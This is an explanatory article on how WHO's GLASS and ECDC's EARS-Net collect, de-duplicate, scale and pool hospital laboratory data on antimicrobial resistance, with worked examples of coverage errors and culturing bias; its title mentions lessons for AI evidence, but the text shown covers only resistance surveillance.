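# Antimicrobial resistance surveillance networks: how WHO GLASS and EARS-Net pool laboratory data, and what this teaches about pooling evidence on deployed AI

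## What resistance surveillance measures and who runs it

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive drugs that once killed them. Surveillance of resistance mostly reuses results from hospital laboratories, which test bacteria from sick patients so that doctors can choose a drug. Public health institutes gather these results from many laboratories to track whether infections are becoming harder to treat across a country or continent. Epidemiologists call this passive surveillance, because nobody ordered the tests for surveillance. The two main international networks are the Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS), run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and the European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network (EARS-Net). The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency in Stockholm, runs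 EARS-Net for the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) estimates that bacterial resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and was associated with 4.7 million. The larger figure includes people who died of a resistant infection but might have died of the same infection even if the drugs had worked. ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025) estimates that resistance directly causes more than 35,000 deaths a year in the EARS-Net countries.

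### How resistance builds up

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman comes to hospital with a high fever. *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives harmlessly in the gut, has infected her bladder and spread to her blood. Her doctor sends a blood sample to the laboratory. Before the result comes back, he starts her on a third-generation cephalosporin, such as cefotaxime or ceftriaxone. These antibiotics are a common first choice for serious infections. If they fail, the usual next step is a carbapenem, such as meropenem or imipenem. Few good drugs remain if the bacteria also resist carbapenems.

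Her *E. coli* may resist the cephalosporin because of an error in copying its DNA or because it acquired a gene from other bacteria. Bacteria divide fast and make copying errors, and occasionally an error changes the part of the cell that the drug attacks or keeps the drug out. Genes often pass between bacteria on small loops of DNA called plasmids, so a strain can pick up a defence that already works. The most important defence here is a family of enzymes that break the cephalosporin apart before it can damage the cell wall. Other enzymes, called carbapenemases, do the same to carbapenems.

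An antibiotic can spread resistance without creating it, by killing the susceptible bacteria and leaving the resistant ones with more room and food. ECDC's *Antimicrobial consumption in the EU/EEA (ESAC-Net)* calls this the "ecological pressure" of antimicrobial use. A week of tablets for a sore throat also acts on the bacteria in the gut, and a resistant strain that gains ground there can later pass to a relative, to another patient on the ward or into the sewage. The woman in the example may therefore have taken no antibiotics for years.

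The patient who takes an antimicrobial gets the benefit, while everybody who needs the drug later bears a very small part of the harm. Resistance therefore accumulates through millions of prescriptions, most of which look sensible one at a time. WHO's *GLASS manual on the management of antimicrobial consumption data* calls antimicrobial use the main driver of resistance. The draft action plan also lists poor infection control, low vaccination coverage, discharges from drug factories and farms, and international travel and trade.

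A single hospital usually has too few resistant infections to reveal a wider trend. For example, ECDC estimates that bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a gut bacterium related to *E. coli*, rose by 61% in the EU between 2019 and 2024, to 3.51 per 100,000 people. A hospital that serves 300,000 people and matches the EU average would have gone from six or seven such patients a year to ten or eleven, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The hospital could just as easily mistake a local outbreak for a national trend, because an outbreak on one ward can double its count while nothing changes in the rest of the country.

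### From one patient's bacteria to a published number

The laboratory puts the woman's blood in a nutrient broth and, if bacteria multiply, grows them on a plate until it has a pure strain, called an *isolate*. An isolate from blood or from cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, is an *invasive isolate*, and EARS-Net accepts only these. Blood is normally sterile, so *E. coli* in it almost certainly means disease. Countries differ much more in when they culture urine or wound swabs, and in how they interpret the results, than they do for blood.

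The laboratory next does *susceptibility testing* to check which antibiotics stop the isolate from growing. In the most direct method, a technician puts the isolate into a row of small wells, each with twice the antibiotic concentration of the one before. The lowest concentration that stops growth is the *minimum inhibitory concentration*, or MIC, measured in milligrams per litre. Many laboratories use a cheaper method, laying paper discs soaked in antibiotic on a plate of bacteria and measuring the clear ring around each disc. A wider ring corresponds to a lower MIC.

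Suppose the MIC of cefotaxime for this isolate is 16 mg/L. The doctor cannot tell from that number alone whether a safe dose will overcome the bacteria in the patient's body. Expert committees therefore set a *clinical breakpoint* for each pair of drug and species, the MIC above which treatment is likely to fail. In Europe, the European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST) sets these breakpoints, and since the data for 2019 EARS-Net has accepted only results based on them.

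The laboratory then reports one of three letters. Under EUCAST's rules, S stands for "susceptible, standard dosing regimen", I for "susceptible, increased exposure", and R for "resistant". An I means the drug should work if the doctor gives more of it, not that the isolate is half resistant. If the upper limit for S were 1 mg/L and R began above 2 mg/L, an isolate with an MIC of 2 would be an I, while an isolate at 4 and the woman's isolate, at 16, would both be an R. ECDC uses the letters because a large part of the data arrives without MICs, so the European figures don't distinguish between those two resistant isolates.

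Laboratories do not all test the same drugs within a group, and ECDC uses the most resistant result for the group. It counts an isolate with an I for imipenem and an R for meropenem as resistant to carbapenems.

Resistance surveillance produces two measures, and mixing them up causes much confusion about resistance trends. The *resistance percentage* is the number of resistant isolates divided by all tested isolates of the same species. The *incidence of resistant infection* is the number of resistant infections per 100,000 people per year. To calculate incidence, ECDC needs to know how many people the reporting laboratories serve, and it relies on each country's estimate of the share of its population they serve, called *population coverage*.

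A hypothetical country has 10 million people, and its reporting laboratories cover half of them. In one year the laboratories find *E. coli* in the blood of 3,000 patients, and the isolates from 450 of those patients resist third-generation cephalosporins.

- Resistance percentage: 450 / 3,000 = 15%
- Incidence: 450 / (10,000,000 × 0.5) × 100,000 = 9 per 100,000

If the laboratories find 3,600 infections the year after, 540 of them resistant, the percentage is still 15% but the incidence has risen to 10.8. More people are falling ill with resistant bacteria, but the percentage does not show this. A doctor choosing a drug for the next patient needs the percentage, while a ministry assessing how much harm resistance does needs the incidence. Published headline figures use both. The EU's targets are incidences, while WHO's estimate that one in six common bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant,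 repeated by the Indian magazine Down To Earth, is a percentage.

### EARSS, EARS-Net, CAESAR and GLASS

European surveillance began with a conference in Denmark in September 1998, titled "Microbial Threat". According to Hospital Healthcare, the scientists, doctors and health officials there concluded that Europe needed an effective surveillance system with the agreement and active involvement of all parties. The European Commission and the Dutch health ministry funded the European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance System (EARSS), and RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health, coordinated it. ECDC's *European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network (EARS-Net)* dates the system to 1998, but one RIVM account dates it to 1999.

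EARSS was a network of national networks from the start, and it kept that form when ECDC took it over on 1 January 2010 and renamed it EARS-Net. Europe's other disease-specific networks were also moving to the new agency. EARS-Net now follows eight species, among them *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. Its membership changed when the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. ECDC stopped collecting British data as of that year and leaves the earlier British results out of its current trends.

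That left a large part of the continent with no systematic surveillance. In 2012 WHO's regional office for Europe, RIVM and the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases set up a sister network, Central Asian and European Surveillance of Antimicrobial Resistance (CAESAR), for countries outside the EU. According to RIVM, CAESAR's designers developed its methods with ECDC so that the two networks' results could be compared. ECDC's *Surveillance of antimicrobial resistance in Europe, 2024 data* reports 2024 data from 30 countries in EARS-Net and 14 in CAESAR. ECDC still warns against quick comparisons between countries, because each national system has its own protocols and practices.

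WHO launched GLASS in 2015, the same year that the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted its first global action plan on resistance. GLASS collects data and also helps countries without working surveillance to build it, a double task that EARS-Net has only in part. Its scope is also wider. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) covers urinary and gastrointestinal infections and gonorrhoea as well as bloodstream infections. It includes more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed cases in all, and 104 countries reported data for 2023.

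GLASS at first covered only resistance, but in 2020 WHO extended it to antibiotic use. *Key findings from WHO's GLASS report* (2020), a July notice by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, already includes "and Use" in the system's name. WHO's *Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) Report* (2021) had a first round of consumption data from 15 countries, and resistance data from 70. The reason for joining the two is that, if use drives resistance, a country with only resistance figures has no data on the cause.

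According to the same report, 729 surveillance sites reported 507,923 infections in GLASS's first data call, in 2017. Three years later, 24,803 sites reported 3.1 million. The number of sites had grown 34-fold but the number of infections only sixfold, so the average per site fell from nearly 700 infections to about 125.

### Who holds the data

ECDC and WHO receive hospital data indirectly, through national institutions. The full record of the woman's infection, including her name and treatment, stays with the hospital and its laboratory. The laboratory sends the test result, with a few details such as her age, sex and ward, to a national institution such as the Robert Koch Institute in Germany or Santé Publique France in France. Representatives nominated by each government then send ECDC a separate result for each isolate. ECDC passes EARS-Net data to WHO's European office, and through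 that office to GLASS, so one *E. coli* isolate from Berlin can count towards German, European and global figures.

Countries outside EARS-Net collect data in a similar way, with simpler tools. *WHONET for GLASS*, a manual for the free laboratory software WHONET, describes hospitals sending electronic files or paper forms to a national coordinating institution, where staff combine the data into totals in the GLASS format. A national reference laboratory works alongside this institution. Its job, according to WHO's *GLASS guidance for national reference laboratories*, is to confirm unusual resistance and check the quality of other laboratories' work. WHO therefore receives totals, such as the number of resistant *E. coli* infections in an age group, rather than data on each isolate.

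Countries therefore control the data. When France did not send isolate-level results for some combinations of species and drug for 2023, ECDC had to estimate them. Countries can also resubmit corrected data for past years, and each new report replaces the ones before it, so published figures can change slightly. ECDC's report of November 2025 put the EU incidence of bloodstream infections with cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* in 2024 at 11.03 per 100,000. A year later, UA.News' *Frequency of antibiotic-resistant infections increased in the EU in 2025* relayed new figures that put the 2024 value at 11.08. The difference is probably due to late corrections.

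### What the figures are for

The oldest use of resistance surveillance is to guide treatment at the bedside. A blood culture and a susceptibility test together usually take a couple of days, and a patient with bacteria in her blood cannot wait that long. Her doctor follows a guideline for "empiric" treatment, which is treatment given before the result is known. The people who write the guideline need to know how often each drug would fail. In the Netherlands they often get this from ISIS-AR, a national database that RIVM started with the country's microbiologists in 2008. If cephalosporin resistance in *E. coli* rises far enough, they have to recommend another drug, quite possibly a carbapenem, and heavier use of carbapenems then selects for carbapenem resistance.

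Governments use the same data to plan. More than 170 countries have a national action plan on resistance, and WHO's draft global plan asks them to put surveillance results to work in infection control, vaccination, the purchase of medicines and early warning of new threats. In the EU the figures also serve as a scoreboard. A Council recommendation of 2023 set five targets for 2030, three for resistance and two for antibiotic use:

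| Indicator for the EU as a whole | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Bloodstream infections with meticillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) | 15% below 2019 (4.79 per 100,000) |
| Bloodstream infections with *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins | 10% below 2019 (9.38 per 100,000) |
| Bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* | 5% below 2019 (2.07 per 100,000) |
| Total consumption of antibiotics | 20% below 2019 |
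| Share of consumption from the "Access" group | at least 65% |

WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups. The first, "Access", covers drugs for common infections that have a lower risk of promoting resistance. The second, "Watch", includes third-generation cephalosporins and carbapenems. By 2025 the EU had met only the MRSA target, a shortfall discussed in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* by Giske, Högberg, Merk and colleagues (2026), who work at ECDC.

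In a 2024 United Nations political declaration, governments promised to cut worldwide deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030. WHO's *GLASS guide on use of national data on antimicrobial use* (2025) notes that they also promised to draw at least 70% of antibiotic use from the Access group. GLASS and EARS-Net count infections in laboratories, not deaths, so measuring progress towards the target for deaths will depend on statistical models that use resistance data as one input.

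In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted the updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance for 2026–2036. WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) presents the plan as the framework for meeting these commitments. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* reports that governments had argued for months beforehand about how to share medical technology, not about surveillance. The draft before the Assembly said that countries should routinely report their national data to GLASS, and noted that only 10% of countries had dedicated domestic funding for their national plans in 2024.

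## From blood sample to European and global figures

Each handover between the hospital and GLASS leaves out some information about the woman's infection. ECDC also deliberately discards some results and scales up the rest to account for laboratories that did not report, so the published incidence is an estimate rather than a count.

### What leaves the hospital

A patient enters surveillance only if a doctor orders a culture, and many infected people never have one. WHO's *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023) notes that in some places people very often treat themselves at home or at a local pharmacy, and that doctors do not sample everyone they suspect of having an infection. Lim, Hantrakun and colleagues examined five years of records from a large Thai hospital in *Impact of low blood culture usage on rates of antimicrobial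 resistance* (2021). About a quarter of the inpatients had a blood culture, and 89% of the cultures grew nothing. Hospitals differ so much in how readily they test that the difference alone can bias surveillance results.

The woman's doctor ordered a culture, but the laboratory may not have tested her isolate against every drug. Some laboratories test only the drugs that the doctor has asked about or is already using. Others test a carbapenem only after an isolate has resisted the usual first-choice drugs, so they will find a higher percentage of carbapenem resistance than if they had tested every isolate. Some laboratories test everything but show the doctor only part of the results, to encourage careful prescribing. WHO wants the surveillance data from these laboratories to come from their full databases, not from the reports that doctors see.

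Countries arrange the next step differently. In Sweden, all resistance surveillance relies on results from clinical laboratories, according to the Public Health Agency of Sweden's *Antibiotic resistance in humans*. Swedish laboratories must also report gut bacteria that carry enzymes that destroy cephalosporins, even when the sample is not blood, so the national agency has data that EARS-Net would not accept. If a country cannot include all its relevant laboratories, ECDC accepts data from a selection of them, called sentinel laboratories.

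ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) reporting protocol 2025* (2025) sets out what the national institute then sends to Stockholm. Each record describes one isolate and one antibiotic, so a laboratory that tests the woman's isolate against eight antibiotics produces eight records. A record has 35 fields. The 11 compulsory ones include the country, the laboratory, a code for the patient, the date, the type of sample, the species, the antibiotic and the letter S, I or R. Age, sex, hospital ward and date of admission are optional. The MIC is also optional, but ECDC strongly encourages countries to send it.

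The record has no field for the diagnosis, the treatment or the outcome. ECDC can count the patients whose *E. coli* resisted cephalosporins, but it cannot check whether they died more often than the others or whether their doctors switched to a better drug in time. To estimate how many deaths resistance causes, ECDC therefore needs death rates from other studies.

Without MICs, ECDC also cannot see resistance building up below the breakpoint. Suppose S runs up to 1 mg/L for some drug, and the typical isolate's MIC in a country rises from 0.06 to 0.5 mg/L over ten years. Stopping the bacteria would now take about eight times the concentration, but every isolate would still get an S, and the resistance percentage would stay at zero. And when EUCAST changes a breakpoint, ECDC cannot reclassify an old result from its letter alone.

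### Through EpiPulse

A data manager at the national institute uploads the records to EpiPulse, ECDC's web portal for infectious disease data. EARS-Net moved to the portal's current module, EpiPulse Cases, in April 2025. The software first checks the format and rejects the whole file if a compulsory field is empty, two records have the same identifier, or ECDC has not yet registered the code of a laboratory new to the network.

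If the file passes, the software produces a report that compares the new data with what the country sent in earlier years, including how many isolates of each species were S, I or R for each drug. This should help the data manager notice any sudden jump. The country then approves or rejects its own upload. These checks are good at finding badly formatted dates and missing laboratories, but they cannot find a wrong result that looks plausible, such as an S for an isolate that a better test would have shown to be R.

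### What EARS-Net discards, and why

EARS-Net's list has eight kinds of bacteria: *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae*, *S. aureus*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, *Enterococcus faecalis*, *Enterococcus faecium* and *Acinetobacter*, a group of related species that ECDC treats as one. A short, fixed list keeps the work manageable for laboratories and lets ECDC compare the same bacteria across countries. ECDC follows resistance in *Salmonella*, tuberculosis and gonorrhoea through other systems. EARS-Net doesn't count bloodstream infections with species that are not on the list, even if they are highly resistant.

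To keep its data comparable, EARS-Net also accepts only isolates from blood and cerebrospinal fluid. More than 99% come from blood, so in practice the network tracks bloodstream infections and has no data on the far more common infections outside the blood. The woman's illness began in her bladder, and if her doctor had cured it there, EARS-Net would have had no record of her *E. coli*, however resistant it was.

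ECDC then keeps only the first isolate per patient, species and year, because patients whose treatment fails are likely to have more cultures than patients who recover quickly. At the Thai hospital, Lim and colleagues found that 23% of the patients who had a blood culture had more than one round of cultures. Suppose ten patients have *E. coli* in their blood, and the bacteria are resistant in two of them. If the laboratory finds the bacteria once in each of the other eight patients but four times in each of these two, half of its 16 isolates are resistant, although only 20% of the patients have a resistant infection.

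The ECDC protocol carries out this de-duplication in four steps:

1. Keep only the records from the first date in the year on which the patient had that species.
2. If the patient had both blood and cerebrospinal fluid samples on that date, keep the cerebrospinal fluid.
3. If there are still several results for the same antibiotic, keep the most resistant one, in the order R, I, S.
4. If there are still duplicates, keep the first.

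Say the laboratory cultures the woman's blood on 4 March and again on 9 March. On 4 March her *E. coli* resists cefotaxime but not meropenem, so her doctor gives her meropenem. By 9 March it resists both. ECDC keeps the records from 4 March and counts her only under cephalosporin resistance. The rule therefore leaves out cases in which resistance to a last-resort drug appears during treatment. A network could count them by keeping each patient's most resistant isolate of the year, but then hospitals that take more cultures would find more resistance.

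De-duplication also depends on the patient code, which is unique only within one laboratory. If the woman moves to a second hospital with its own laboratory, which also finds *E. coli* in her blood, she is counted as two patients. She is also counted twice if she has one infection in December and another in January. ECDC could link her records across laboratories only if countries used a common code, but that would make patients easier to identify.

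The same preference for the most resistant result within an antibiotic group gives every isolate a single result, even though laboratories test different drugs. The rule is cautious, since it is more likely to overcount resistance than to undercount it. But a laboratory that tests cefotaxime, ceftriaxone and ceftazidime has three chances of finding resistance to third-generation cephalosporins, compared with one chance for a laboratory that tests only one of them. EARS-Net also collects results for the carbapenem ertapenem, but ECDC bases its carbapenem figures on imipenem and meropenem alone, so an isolate that resists only ertapenem does not count as carbapenem-resistant.

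ECDC does not show a resistance percentage for a country with fewer than 20 tested isolates of a species. With ten isolates, a single patient would move the percentage by ten points. Even 20 isolates give an imprecise estimate. If 4 out of 20 are resistant, the percentage is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. The rule removes the most erratic figures for small countries and rare species, but readers still need to check how many isolates each remaining percentage is based on.

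### What GLASS collects

A country can start reporting to GLASS with a single surveillance site, and WHO expects it to add more until the sites reflect the whole population. The 2023 manual covers more than the four infection types in WHO's 2025 report. It adds cerebrospinal fluid samples for meningitis, lower-airway samples for pneumonia, and rectal and throat swabs for gonorrhoea. It also adds five bacteria, including *P. aeruginosa* and the two types of *Salmonella* that cause typhoid and paratyphoid fever.

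This wider scope includes infections that EARS-Net leaves out, such as the woman's original bladder infection, but the results are harder to interpret. Bacteria in urine, unlike those in blood, may live there without causing harm. WHO relies on doctors having a medical reason to send each sample, which reduces the number of harmless bacteria counted but doesn't eliminate them. Doctors also often treat simple bladder infections without sending urine to a laboratory, so difficult cases are overrepresented in the samples tested.

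Countries send GLASS their counts of susceptible and resistant infections for each type of sample, species and antibiotic, split by age, sex and origin. Origin means whether the patient probably caught the infection in hospital or in the community. Under the GLASS definition, as Lim and colleagues describe it, an infection is community-origin if the first positive sample was taken in the first two calendar days of the hospital stay, and hospital-origin if it was taken later. The woman had her blood taken on arrival, so her infection counts as community-origin.

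Totals are easier to send and reveal less about patients, but they don't show which resistances occur together. Suppose a country reports 100 *E. coli* infections, of which 30 resist cephalosporins and 30 resist fluoroquinolones, another common group of antibiotics. Anywhere from 0 to 30 of the infections could resist both. Doctors need to know how many do, because if none do, at least one of the two drugs works for every patient, but if 30 do, neither drug works for those 30 patients. ECDC can calculate this overlap because it receives one record per isolate and drug. Since the 2023 manual, countries may also send GLASS anonymous records for individual patients, which WHO expects will improve its analyses.

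GLASS also accepts two kinds of data. *Isolate-based* data cover only patients in whom the laboratory found one of the target bacteria. *Sample-based* data cover everyone who had a sample taken, including those whose sample grew nothing. WHO encourages countries to send sample-based data. EARS-Net collects isolate-based data, but separately asks each country for its total number of blood cultures.

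The records from the Thai hospital make the difference concrete. Over five years, 868 patients had *E. coli* in their blood that resisted third-generation cephalosporins. Lim and colleagues express this in three ways:

- Among the 1,959 patients with *E. coli* in their blood, 44% had a resistant strain.
- Among the 81,036 patients who had a blood culture, the rate was 1,071 per 100,000.
- Among the 1.8 million people in the hospital's area, the incidence was 9.5 per 100,000 per year.

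A country with isolate-based data can calculate the first figure but not the second. The third requires a reliable estimate of how many people the hospital serves, and much of the uncertainty in the European figures comes from this estimate.

### From reported cases to a whole country

Few countries have every laboratory in EARS-Net, so ECDC scales up the reported cases by population coverage:

- Estimated cases in a country = reported resistant cases / population coverage
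- Incidence in a country = estimated cases / national population × 100,000
- EU incidence = sum of the estimated cases in all countries / EU population × 100,000

Suppose a country of 10 million people reports 60 bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* and says its laboratories cover 15% of the population. ECDC estimates 60 / 0.15 = 400 cases, or 4 per 100,000. If the true coverage is 20%, the correct estimate is 60 / 0.20 = 300 cases, or 3 per 100,000. Understating coverage by five percentage points therefore raises the estimated incidence by a third.

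The same error distorts the estimate much less when coverage is high. A country that reports 360 cases at 90% coverage also gets an estimate of 400. If its true coverage is 95%, the estimate should be 379, so 400 is only about 6% too high. The error does not affect the resistance percentage in either country, because that percentage is calculated without coverage.

Small errors in coverage figures are hard to avoid. Experts nominated by each government supply the figures, which ECDC describes as an indication of crude coverage because hospitals' catchment areas overlap and patients travel for care. If a country gives no figure for a year, ECDC uses the previous year's. If that is missing too, it uses the next year's, and then tries more distant years in the same order.

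Even with an exact coverage figure, the estimate could be wrong, because dividing by coverage assumes that people outside the reporting area get resistant infections as often as people inside it. Suppose the 15% are served by big university hospitals, which attract the sickest patients, and resistant infections are half as common in the rest of the country. The other 85% would then have 170 cases, not 340, and the true total would be 230, while ECDC would still publish 400.

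For this reason ECDC also asks each country to rate how representative its data are. The geographic rating is high if the laboratories cover all the main regions, medium if they cover most, and low if they cover only a few areas. The hospital rating depends on whether the mix of hospitals resembles that of the country's acute care hospitals overall. The isolate rating depends on whether the isolates reflect the bacteria that cause invasive infections in those hospitals. The table below shows ECDC's 2024 ratings for selected countries. Its last column is 100 divided by the percentage coverage, which is the number of infections each reported case adds to the estimate.

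| Country | Population coverage | Geography | Hospitals | Isolates | Estimated infections per reported case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 100% | High | High | High | 1.0 |
| France | 57% | High | High | High | 1.8 |
| Germany | 50% | High | High | High | 2.0 |
| Bulgaria | 45% | Medium | Medium | Medium | 2.2 |
| Belgium | 40% | Medium | Medium | High | 2.5 |
| Spain | 29% | Medium | High | High | 3.4 |
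| Poland | 20% | Medium | Medium | High | 5.0 |
| Romania | 15% | Low | Low | Low | 6.7 |

Of the 30 countries, 23 rate themselves high on all three counts, and only Romania has a low rating on any. Six countries have coverage below 50%. ECDC advises caution with the incidence figures of any country whose coverage is below 100%, and more caution if any of its ratings is below high. It footnotes these lower ratings in its country tables.

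The ratings are useful but fairly crude warnings. A country could rate its geographic coverage high with one large hospital in each region and no small hospitals, although its hospital rating should then be lower. ECDC does not use the ratings to correct its figures. A Romanian case counts nearly seven times as much as a Danish one in the EU total, even though Romania considers its own data unrepresentative.

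Poland's recent trend shows how much this matters. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *W Europie narasta zagrożenie bakteriami. W Polsce wzrost zakażeń o 393 proc* cites ECDC figures showing that the incidence of bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* in Poland rose from 1.38 per 100,000 in 2019 to 6.81 in 2025. In a country of about 36.5 million people, the 2025 rate amounts to nearly 2,500 infections. If coverage was still 20%, as in 2024, laboratories reported only about 500 of them.

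A mistake about coverage is unlikely to have produced the whole increase. If the 2019 figure was right and nothing had changed since, the Polish laboratories would have had to cover nearly the entire country in 2025 while reporting 20% coverage. A more serious worry is that the reporting hospitals may be unrepresentative, because scaling up from 20% coverage would multiply the cases from a few large outbreaks by five. The rise is probably real, but the figure of 393% is unreliable.

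### Combining countries and years

For the EU's resistance percentages ECDC uses a different correction, a mean weighted by population:

- EU mean percentage = sum over all countries of (resistance percentage × share of the total population)

Pooling all isolates without weighting would give too much influence to countries that report many of them. Suppose one country has 80 million people and 10% resistance, and another has 20 million people and 40% resistance. If the first sends 2,000 isolates and the second sends 8,000, pooling gives 3,400 resistant isolates out of 10,000, or 34%. Weighting by population gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

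Weighting by population corrects for how many isolates a country sends, but not for which laboratories they come from. Romania's percentage is weighted by its whole population, even though the laboratories behind it serve only 15% of Romanians. The weighted mean is also not exactly the share of European infections that are resistant, because countries are weighted by population rather than by how many of these infections they have.

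Both corrections have problems when a country sends no data. France did not report isolate-level data for 2023, except for *S. pneumoniae*. It has about 15% of the EU's population, so leaving it out would have changed the European figures. If resistance were 10% in France and 20% everywhere else every year, the EU mean would be 18.5% with France and 20% without it. A graph would show a rise in 2023 and a fall in 2024, even though resistance had not changed.

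ECDC filled the gap by *imputation*, replacing missing data with estimates. For each pair of species and drug, it took the midpoint between the French counts for 2022 and 2024. For example, if there were 1,000 resistant and 9,000 susceptible isolates in 2022, and 1,200 and 9,800 in 2024, the values for 2023 would be 1,100 and 9,400. ECDC then generated artificial isolates to match these counts, and set French coverage for 2023 at the mean of 2022 and 2024. It included the artificial isolates in the European totals but not in the figures for France itself.

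This is a reasonable fix for a single year, since national resistance levels usually change slowly, but it cannot reproduce anything unusual that happened in France in 2023. It also had to wait for the 2024 data, because the straight line had to be drawn between known values on either side of 2023. The artificial isolates match the totals for each drug but may not have the right combinations of resistance, so they are of little use for estimating how many French infections resisted several drugs at once.

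A trend can also mislead when every country reports, because the set of reporting laboratories can change. Suppose that in 2020 a country's data come from ten university hospitals, where 20% of isolates are resistant. By 2024 smaller hospitals have joined, where 10% are resistant, and together they send as many isolates as the university hospitals. The national percentage has fallen from 20% to 15%, although resistance has not changed in any hospital.

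When ECDC tests whether a resistance percentage has risen or fallen over five years, it therefore repeats the test using only the laboratories that reported in all five. In the example, the university hospitals would stay at 20% and the decline would disappear. However, this check can leave too few isolates to distinguish a real trend from chance. It also works only if a country uses the same code for each laboratory every year, because a laboratory with a new code looks like one that has closed and another that has opened.

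ECDC describes this check for resistance percentages but not for incidences, and the EU's three resistance targets are all incidences. When new laboratories join, the incidence stays accurate only if the country raises its coverage figure by the right amount. If a country's true coverage grows from 15% to 20% and its experts still report 15%, the incidence of every resistant infection there will appear to rise by a third.

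## Who gets tested: the bias from culturing mainly severe cases

ECDC can correct for missing laboratories and repeated cultures, but not for patients whose blood was never tested. In many hospitals, doctors start treatment without a blood test and take blood only if the patient is very ill or does not improve. Resistant bacteria are more common in these patients than in infected patients generally, so their results overstate the resistance percentage.

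### Treating first and testing later

Cost, as well as the wait for a result, leads doctors to treat without ordering a blood culture. *Surveillance strategies using routine microbiology for antimicrobial resistance* (Lim, Ashley and colleagues, 2021) reports that in poorer countries antibiotics may cost less than the test, there may be no insurance to pay for it, and laboratory supplies can cost twice as much as in rich countries. Because many cultures grow nothing, testing can also look like a waste of money.

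Culturing habits vary widely, even between neighbouring countries. *Insights of SEDRIC, the Surveillance and Epidemiology of Drug-Resistant Infections Consortium* (2025) describes a survey of 1,070 doctors and 238 final-year medical students in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. The likelihood of taking a culture from a patient who arrived with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ranged from 30% to 90% across the three countries.

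Suppose that 1,000 people in a region of 2 million get *E. coli* in their blood in one year, and that 200 of the strains resist cephalosporins. All the patients get a cephalosporin first. It fails in 80% of the resistant infections and in 10% of the susceptible ones, for instance because a patient has an abscess that the drug cannot reach. The published figures then depend on whom the doctors culture:

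| Patients cultured | Resistant / all isolates | Resistance percentage | Incidence per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 / 1,000 | 20% | 10 |
| Everyone whose treatment fails | 160 / 240 | 67% | 8 |
| Half of those whose treatment fails | 80 / 120 | 67% | 4 |

The two measures are biased in opposite directions because they have different denominators. When doctors don't test the patients who recover, they leave mostly susceptible isolates out of the total tested, which raises the percentage resistant. The population stays at 2 million however few patients they test, so every resistant infection they miss lowers the measured incidence.

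This can harm patient care. A committee that saw 67% resistance would probably tell doctors to start with a carbapenem, although a cephalosporin would still suit 80% of new patients.

de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, describe the same pattern while criticising a well-known forecast of deaths. If hospitals test few patients but still find every resistant infection, the percentage is too high and the incidence is correct. If they test so few that they miss resistant infections as well, the percentage is higher still and the incidence is too low. They also call the percentage "too low" when hospitals culture very often, because mild cases dilute the resistant ones. That is debatable. *E. coli* in the blood of a mildly ill patient is still an infection, so the percentage is right for bloodstream infections as a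 whole and too low only for the severe ones.

Late cultures can also misclassify where an infection began. Suppose the woman's doctor had started the cephalosporin without taking blood. Her strain resists it, so she would probably still have had a fever on the fifth day, and he might have ordered a culture then. The laboratory would have found the same resistant *E. coli*, but GLASS would have counted the infection as hospital-origin because the sample was taken more than two days after she was admitted, although she brought it from home.

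A man in the next bed with a susceptible strain would have recovered on the same drug and gone home without a culture, so surveillance would have missed him. If his doctor had taken blood on the third day, the antibiotic might already have killed so many of the bacteria that nothing grew. Doctors can also miss infections that begin in hospital, or culture them late, but the origin of those infections is still recorded correctly. When community infections are recorded as hospital infections, a health ministry can misjudge where resistance spreads, and it may spend money on ward hygiene when many of the patients were infected before they arrived.

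### What happens when a hospital tests less

Lim and colleagues measured these effects using 2011 to 2015 records from the Thai hospital, Sunpasitthiprasong Hospital in Ubon Ratchathani. It has nearly 1,200 beds and cultured 242,098 blood samples from 81,036 patients. With so many cultures, the researchers could delete some from the records and see how the resistance figures changed.

The researchers grouped all of a patient's cultures within two days into one episode. They then kept a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the patients' first episodes, and kept all later episodes to represent delayed cultures. This usually removed patients with only one episode and left those with several in the data with a later first culture. The researchers ran each version 200 times on random resamples of the records (bootstrapping) and took the median result.

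With 10% of the first episodes left, the hospital's culture rate fell from 82 to 26 per 1,000 patient-days, where one patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day. The figures for cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* changed as follows:

| | All cultures | 10% of first episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance percentage, community-origin | 42% | 42% |
| Resistance percentage, hospital-origin | 53% | 70% |
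| Resistance percentage, all | 44% | 57% |
| Incidence per 100,000, community-origin | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Incidence per 100,000, hospital-origin | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Incidence per 100,000, all | 9.5 | 2.4 |

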